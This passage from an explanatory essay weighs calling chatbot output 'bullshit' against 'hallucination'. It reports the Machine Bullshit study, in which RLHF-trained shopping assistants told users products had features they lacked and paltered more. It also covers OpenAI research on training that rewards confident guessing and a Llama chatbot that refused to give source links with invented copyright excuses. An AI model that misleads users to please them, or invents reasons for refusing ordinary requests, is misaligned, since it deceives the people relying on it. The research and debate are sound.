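The index would not work for a model that called all four statements true, because its claims would not vary and the correlation would be undefined. This is an odd gap, since a speaker who says yes to everything is about as indifferent to truth as possible.

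The main experiment used two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, as shopping assistants. The researchers compared each with a version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that rewards answers people rate highly. Here the training aimed at users' immediate satisfaction. In 3,600 scenarios a user wanted a product with a certain feature, and the assistant had private information that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked it, or that nobody had specified. Llama-3-8b told users that the product had the feature in these percentages of cases:

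| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The association between the information the assistant had and what it claimed fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on Cramér's V, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers found little sign that the model had become confused about the facts, but it had mostly stopped reporting them.

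These results partly support Hicks, Humphries and Slater, since a model trained to please people did write with little regard to truth. But the same model wrote with much more regard to truth before that training, so the disregard is not simply part of being an LLM. The models were also small and the training crude by current standards, so the numbers are a poor guide to the chatbots people use now.

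*Machine Bullshit* also counted four kinds of misleading language, using another LLM as the judge. All four became more common after RLHF. "Paltering", which means saying true things to mislead, increased the most and became nearly twice as damaging to users' choices. In separate tests on 2,400 scenarios, instructing models to reason before answering increased paltering and empty rhetoric. The LLM judge's labels are weaker evidence than the shopping claims, because people who judged the same texts agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance.

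The index also presupposes that the model has beliefs. The researchers estimate them by asking a multiple-choice question and recording the probability that the model gives to the first piece of its answer. Someone who thinks chatbots have no beliefs can accept the numbers only as a measure of how well two kinds of output from one program agree. The index does not check whether the beliefs are true. A model that is confidently wrong and says what it "believes" scores close to 0, and *Machine Bullshit* treats its errors as honest mistakes.

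### Judging the text instead of the process

Paltering is awkward for any definition of bullshit based on indifference to truth, because a speaker has to pay attention to the truth to mislead people with it. Cova gives two examples of bullshit whose writers took care to say nothing false. A French menu lists sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". A student who spent two months typing survey results into a spreadsheet writes on his CV that he was responsible for "data management, integration and integrity".

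Frankfurt and the Glasgow philosophers give process-based accounts, in which something is bullshit because of how, or in what state of mind, someone produced it. Cova proposes an output-based account, in which the fault is in the text itself. As Wyatt describes Cova's account, an assertion is bullshit if it appears to make an interesting contribution to some inquiry, but a minimally competent person who looked at it closely would find the contribution much less interesting.

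Gunkel and Coghlan favor an output-based account of LLM bullshit, partly to avoid the complaint about anthropomorphism, since a reader can find fault with a text without attributing any attitude to the program. They also point out that even a model trained for correctness sometimes produces text that is false, illogical, shallow or pseudo-profound. The text's flaws explain why it is bullshit, while the model's general indifference cannot. Finally, they want the word to apply to only some of what chatbots write.

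Wyatt illustrates this with two cases. In one, a user asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on deflationary theories of truth, and it lists five that don't exist. In the other, a philosopher uploads a draft to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asks for the kind of report a hard-headed journal referee would write. The report identifies serious flaws that the philosopher had missed, and the article improves. Both responses are bullshit on the Glasgow account, but hardly anyone would call the second one that.

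Since Gunkel and Coghlan did not work out a detailed definition, Wyatt offers a simplified version of Cova's: an assertion that someone offers as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit exactly when it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. By this definition, the invented articles are bullshit because the user wanted real ones, but the referee report is not. Wyatt concludes that LLMs are bullshitters in some contexts but not in all.

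Wyatt's definition gives sensible results in both cases but not for honest mistakes. Suppose a railway clerk looks up the last train in the official timetable and reads out the time correctly, but the timetable contains a misprint and the traveller misses the train. The answer furthered none of the traveller's aims, so by Wyatt's definition it was bullshit. Most people would call it a mistake, and they would presumably say the same of a chatbot that accurately reported an error on an official website. A wrong answer may help narrow the search in a long investigation, but it doesn't help this traveller.

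Cova's longer definition handles the timetable case better. Under it, someone who inspects a claim closely has to ask whether it is true "or at least based on reasonable evidence", and an official timetable is reasonable evidence. Wyatt's simplification drops this allowance for evidence.

Lucky guesses raise the opposite problem. If a student who has read nothing guesses the right date for a battle, the guess furthers the inquiry and so is not bullshit, although the student is just the sort of speaker Frankfurt had in mind. Wyatt can still say that the student was *bullshitting*, if guesses like that usually fail. But that judgement depends on how the answer was produced, which users have a reason to care about. They often cannot check an answer themselves, and knowing how a chatbot produced it helps them decide how far to trust the next one.

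### Stories and apologies

Much of what chatbots write is not an attempt to state facts. Fisher's definition of bullshit exempts fiction, and Wyatt's covers only assertions, as the Glasgow definition presumably does. A poem about a talking fox is therefore not bullshit under any of these definitions, unless one takes literally the claim that everything ChatGPT writes is bullshit.

Apologies are a harder case, because people do find something hollow in them. *Chatbot apologies*, by the philosophers P.D. Magnus, Alessandra Buccella and Jason D'Cruz, describes a user who told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its wrong answers had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" and wanted to help make things right. The philosophers call such apologies bullshit, "to put the point bluntly", but their explanation has little to do with truth. Apologising is something a person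 does, like passing a verdict, and a serious apology involves accepting responsibility, feeling regret and undertaking not to repeat the wrong. They argue that a chatbot cannot do these things.

A user can learn something from a chatbot's sentence about the world by treating it as if it were testimony, but they learn nothing about the world outside the chatbot by pretending that its apology is real.

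Some apologies do contain assertions. In another of their examples, a user asked a chatbot running on Meta's Llama model for links to its sources. It refused and apologised, and when pressed it explained that links might infringe copyright or look like endorsements. When the user objected that this made no sense, the chatbot admitted that it should not have made those claims, blamed its training data and instructions, and apologised again. The excuses about copyright and endorsement are good candidates for bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, while the apologies fail because there is no one to take the blame.

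## Is "bullshit" a better word than "hallucination"?

People might do well to call chatbot text "bullshit" even if it isn't strictly that, because an inexact word can still be useful. Programmers, for example, call a fault in a program a "bug". But even if "bullshit" is accurate, another word might serve people better, since an accurate description can do harm, as when a doctor describes a patient's weight correctly and the patient stops coming.

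Hicks, Humphries and Slater think the choice of word matters a good deal in practice. They point out that investors, policymakers and the public rarely know how LLMs work, and decide how to treat them partly based on the metaphors they hear.

### The case against "hallucination"

In Scientific American, the Glasgow philosophers use the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating towards him. His eyes usually serve him well, but this time something has gone wrong. An LLM doesn't see anything, but someone who hears that ChatGPT "hallucinated" a court case may imagine a similar lapse in a system that normally sees the world correctly.

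They expect several bad effects from this picture. People who think of errors as lapses will trust the rest of the output too much. Engineers will try to correct what the machine "sees". Enthusiasts will overrate the technology, and other people may become needlessly alarmed. Users may treat the program as a person. The Scientific American article mentions a Google employee who became convinced that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Companies can also blame the model for a bad answer instead of taking responsibility, a worry the paper takes from the technology journalist Benj Edwards.

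The worry about trust is a good one, because a chatbot's wrong answers usually sound just like its right ones. The worry about engineers has proved weaker. "ChatGPT is bullshit" says that the metaphor suggests connecting chatbots to real sources, and that attempts to do so had failed. But Fast Company wrote soon after the paper appeared that this remedy had reduced hallucinations in many contexts, though they persisted. The metaphor was therefore useful if it did lead engineers to try this.

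Pantsar and Fabry found a footnote in the GPT-4 technical report in which OpenAI acknowledged that "hallucination" might make the model seem human and give people wrong ideas about how it learns. OpenAI kept using the word anyway. Pantsar and Fabry suspect a commercial motive, since "hallucination" sounds better than "mistake". They offer no evidence for this, but the suspicion is reasonable.

"Bullshit" may put the blame in the wrong place. "ChatGPT is a bullshitter" blames the program, just as "ChatGPT hallucinated" does, while "OpenAI sells a product that invents court cases" would name the company. The judge who dealt with the lawyer's invented citations used neither metaphor and called them "bogus judicial decisions".

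### Confabulation, or just "wrong"

Edwards preferred "confabulation", which in psychology means filling a gap in memory with a convincing story, without intending to deceive. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject this term too. They say it makes the program sound human and suggests that the program fills gaps only when it gets something wrong, whereas it is always predicting the next word.

According to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Gunkel and Coghlan defend the use of metaphors for chatbots and think "hallucinate" and "confabulate" are more apt than Frankfurt's "bullshit". A metaphor doesn't have to fit in every respect, and "confabulation" fits in some. A patient who confabulates speaks fluently, isn't lying, and gives the listener no sign that anything is wrong. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (2023), Smith, Greaves and Panch suggested that changing the metaphor could lead to new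 ways of understanding LLMs.

"Confabulation" has since acquired a precise technical use. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* calls an answer a confabulation if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning it changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers the program uses. For example, a model may name the right variant of a protein on one attempt and the wrong one on the next when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. But a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat the same wrong answer every time. Asking a question several times can therefore expose a confabulation but not a misconception. "Bullshit" in the Glasgow sense covers both kinds of error, as well as correct answers, so it doesn't distinguish them.

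"Hallucination" is not precise either. The definitions that *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collected from other publications range from any false information to a confident response that the training data do not justify. A falsehood that a chatbot copied from its training data would be a hallucination under the first definition but not the second.

Pantsar and Fabry would drop "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" alike. They think a metaphor is useful when something familiar helps people understand something unfamiliar. It fails if the two things are too different, if nobody can say which parts correspond, or if the familiar thing is itself unclear. They think "hallucination" fails in all three ways, because chatbots have no conscious experiences, hallucinating is a kind of perceiving while writing is a kind of acting, and researchers don't agree on what hallucinations are. They also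 reject "confabulation", because a chatbot has no personal past to misremember, and "bullshit", because it implies an agenda that a chatbot does not have. They suggest words such as "inaccurate" and "wrong" instead, and ask what a metaphor would add.

Calling an answer "bullshit" rather than just "wrong" can also warn users about the next answer, because it implies that a confident tone is no evidence of truth. Pantsar and Fabry object that even ordinary people understand these words in different ways, but that standard is rather strict, since the same is true of many metaphors that work well. Their better point is that some people will take the words literally, because people are less sure that chatbots have no desires than they are about thermostats.

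### In the university

Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, asks when it is a good idea to call bullshit on an AI program. He says that anyone who does so must understand what LLMs are, how they function and what they produce, and must be able to recognise bullshit. That is a lot to ask of students, though Hicks hoped the word would influence them too.

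Routledge thinks the word "bullshit" does harm in universities. In Times Higher Education, he describes three camps. "Prohibitionists" would ban AI from assessed work and catch offenders with detection software, declarations and interviews. "Diversionists" would set tasks that AI can't yet do, or return to supervised exams. "Critical inclusionists", whom Routledge favours, build AI into their teaching and show students how it works and how to question what it writes. He says calling all of AI's output bullshit encourages the first two camps.

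Routledge essentially argues for harm reduction. Since students will use AI anyway, he would rather shape how they use it than push them to hide it. In a 2025 survey, 88% of undergraduates said they had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53% the year before. When researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-generated coursework, 94% of it went undetected, and it earned marks about half a degree classification above the average student's. Routledge also wants teachers to ask why so many students would rather not do their own work, and he blames impersonal courses and high-stakes, one-shot assessments.

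He proposes replacing "bullshit" with words for particular faults. "Botsplaining" is explanation that sounds confident but has no basis, and "botlicking" is the flattery that can keep students from thinking critically.

Routledge's figures suggest that bans are hard to enforce, but they do not show that the word "bullshit" makes anyone favour a ban. The word can also start a discussion. Glessmer (2024), in *According to Hicks et al 2004 ChatGPT is bullshit*, planned to have people read the paper before they discussed the subject in her next class on AI. Routledge, replying to a reader under his article, granted that the Glasgow critique was memorable and had started a valuable debate. He objected that it was too indiscriminate, and he is right, because telling students that every sentence is bullshit does not teach them which sentences to check. But "botsplaining" is close to what most people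 mean by bullshit, so Routledge has kept a narrower version of the idea.

The Glasgow authors were concerned with a different problem, ChatGPT's prestige. Hicks told Times Higher Education in 2024 that unprepared students may find it easier to outsource their thinking to an expensive, heavily promoted machine that acts as if it understands, when they "probably understand things better than they think". Humphries linked students' faith in ChatGPT to a wider belief that "tech bros" will solve society's problems, and gave Elon Musk's hyperloop as an example of how that belief can disappoint. A rude word like "bullshit" may well help to reduce that prestige.

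Hicks also said that he was seeing many more C and D grades among first- and second-year students, most likely because of AI. The Reading result suggests the opposite, though the two don't strictly conflict, because Hicks was giving an impression from his own marking and the Reading researchers tested AI-generated coursework rather than work students wrote with AI's help. But if a chatbot's essay can earn a better mark than the average student's, calling it bullshit will not deter a student who mainly wants the mark.

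A reader of Routledge's article gave a reason not to let a chatbot write an essay even if every word were true. The reader described a university as a gym for the mind, and pointed out that people still run and cycle to keep fit even though driving is quicker.

Flenady and Sparrow (2025), in *Cut the bullshit*, use Frankfurt in a larger argument that AI systems are neither tutors nor collaborators. They begin with Plato's worry that written words circulate without an author to defend them. Universities address this by attributing claims to named authors and training readers to assess them. Chatbot text brings the problem back because nobody is answerable for it. A person who asserts something takes on a duty to give reasons if asked. Others can hold a human bullshitter to this duty even though he neglects it, but they cannot hold a chatbot to it, which leaves what Flenady and Sparrow call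 a "testimony gap".

The usual advice is that students should check the output themselves. Flenady and Sparrow call this perverse, because students are still learning how to assess such claims. They also predict a vicious circle in which the more machines replace teachers, the less able and willing students will be to check the machines, because students come to care about a subject's standards through teachers who hold them to those standards.

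This conflicts with Routledge, who recommends ChatGPT as a "judgement-free, 24-hour Socratic tutor". Who is right probably depends on the task. A first-year student can't check a summary of Kant without reading Kant, but she can judge whether an objection raised in a practice debate is any good.

Flenady and Sparrow's argument also depends less on the word "bullshit" than their title suggests. They allow that AI may be right most of the time, and the testimony gap they describe would remain even if a chatbot tracked the truth very well. They don't want a total ban, which they consider neither possible nor desirable, and this counts against Routledge's fear that the word leads to prohibition.

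### How researchers use the two words

The idea has produced at least one new word, "botshit", though its meaning varies. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports it as a name for the Frankfurtian bullshit that chatbots create. Times Higher Education reported that academics were using it for the bland AI text in students' work. Others use it for the result of relying on chatbot text uncritically, a definition that puts some of the responsibility on the user.

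The *Primer* also shows how hard it is to give up the old word. It says that LLMs "do not hallucinate" but produce bullshit in the technical sense. It then doubts that a "hallucination-free design" is possible and describes getting similar "hallucinations" from several chatbots. The examples it calls bullshit are academic references that were plausible but untrue. In the Glasgow sense, correct references would have been bullshit too, so the *Primer* is using "bullshit" as another word for hallucination.

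A practical reason for this is that developers want to count errors and compare models, and the *Primer* cites a "Hallucination Index" that does so. Nobody could build such a ranking on the Glasgow definition, because every model would score 100%. The Bullshit Index does vary between models, but it doesn't count errors.

Philosophers have taken up "bullshit" more readily. According to the University of Kent's project page *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, many of them now prefer it for AI output. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, goes further, saying that it functions as a technical label in the journal *AI & Society*. The evidence for this is thin, since DeVilling describes only two papers that use the word, one of them by Sparrow and Flenady, and two others that make related points with phrases such as "sophistry on steroids". DeVilling's own title also calls the chatbot a liar, though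 Frankfurt distinguished bullshitters from liars.

OpenAI's researchers still use the word "hallucination". "Why language models hallucinate", a 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that models hallucinate because standard training and tests reward guessing. The company's summary, which Wyatt quotes, defines a hallucination without reference to perception, as a case where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true".

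Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting a question right, and the test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing earns 0.3 points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so a model that always guesses will score higher. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, and the model would do better to admit ignorance. In general, if a test deducts *k* points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 75% for a three-point penalty.

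DeVilling starts from Frankfurt's concept of bullshit and reaches much the same diagnosis. The people who rate answers during training tend to prefer complete and confident ones, so a model with no access to shipping records will still say that a package should arrive in three to five business days. DeVilling proposes rewarding "I don't know" where it is appropriate, which is also the natural remedy for the problem Kalai and colleagues describe. Researchers can evidently find the same fault using either word, which is further reason to doubt that "hallucination" misleads engineers.

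In April 2026, an article in The Bachelor about the Kalai paper called "hallucinate" unfortunate because it suggests that LLMs have something like perception that occasionally malfunctions. The article still used the term in its headline, "Humility and hallucinations". The criticism of the word is fair, but it doesn't apply to the paper's explanation, which treats confident guesses as behavior that training rewarded, not as a malfunction.

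### Does the choice of word change what users do?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater expect "bullshit" to make users more careful, while Routledge expects it to shut down discussion. Neither side cites an experiment comparing the two words, and the studies described below tested other things.

How people describe LLMs can affect what others believe about them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants who watched a video presenting LLMs as companions credited them with more developed thoughts and feelings than other participants did. Videos presenting LLMs as machines or tools changed attitudes such as trust, but not beliefs about LLMs' mental capacities. This is mildly discouraging for the Glasgow authors, who hope that the phrase "bullshit machine" will make people less inclined to see a chatbot as a person. But a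 video is a much stronger intervention than a phrase, so the experiment is only a rough guide.

Other studies looked at how people react to the errors themselves. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said hallucinations had not changed their trust in LLMs, 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a significant one. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people often responded to a hallucination by lowering their expectations or changing how they would rely on the chatbot. One participant in the first study, who had never heard of hallucinations until the survey showed them an example, wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me" now made them feel insecure, so a single example described as a "hallucination" was enough to produce the reaction the Glasgow authors want.

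Researchers could easily test the two words directly. They could show two groups the same chatbot errors, calling them "hallucinations" for one group and "bullshit" for the other, and then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong answers to work with. Which group caught more of the wrong answers without rejecting the right ones would matter more than which group trusted the chatbot less overall.
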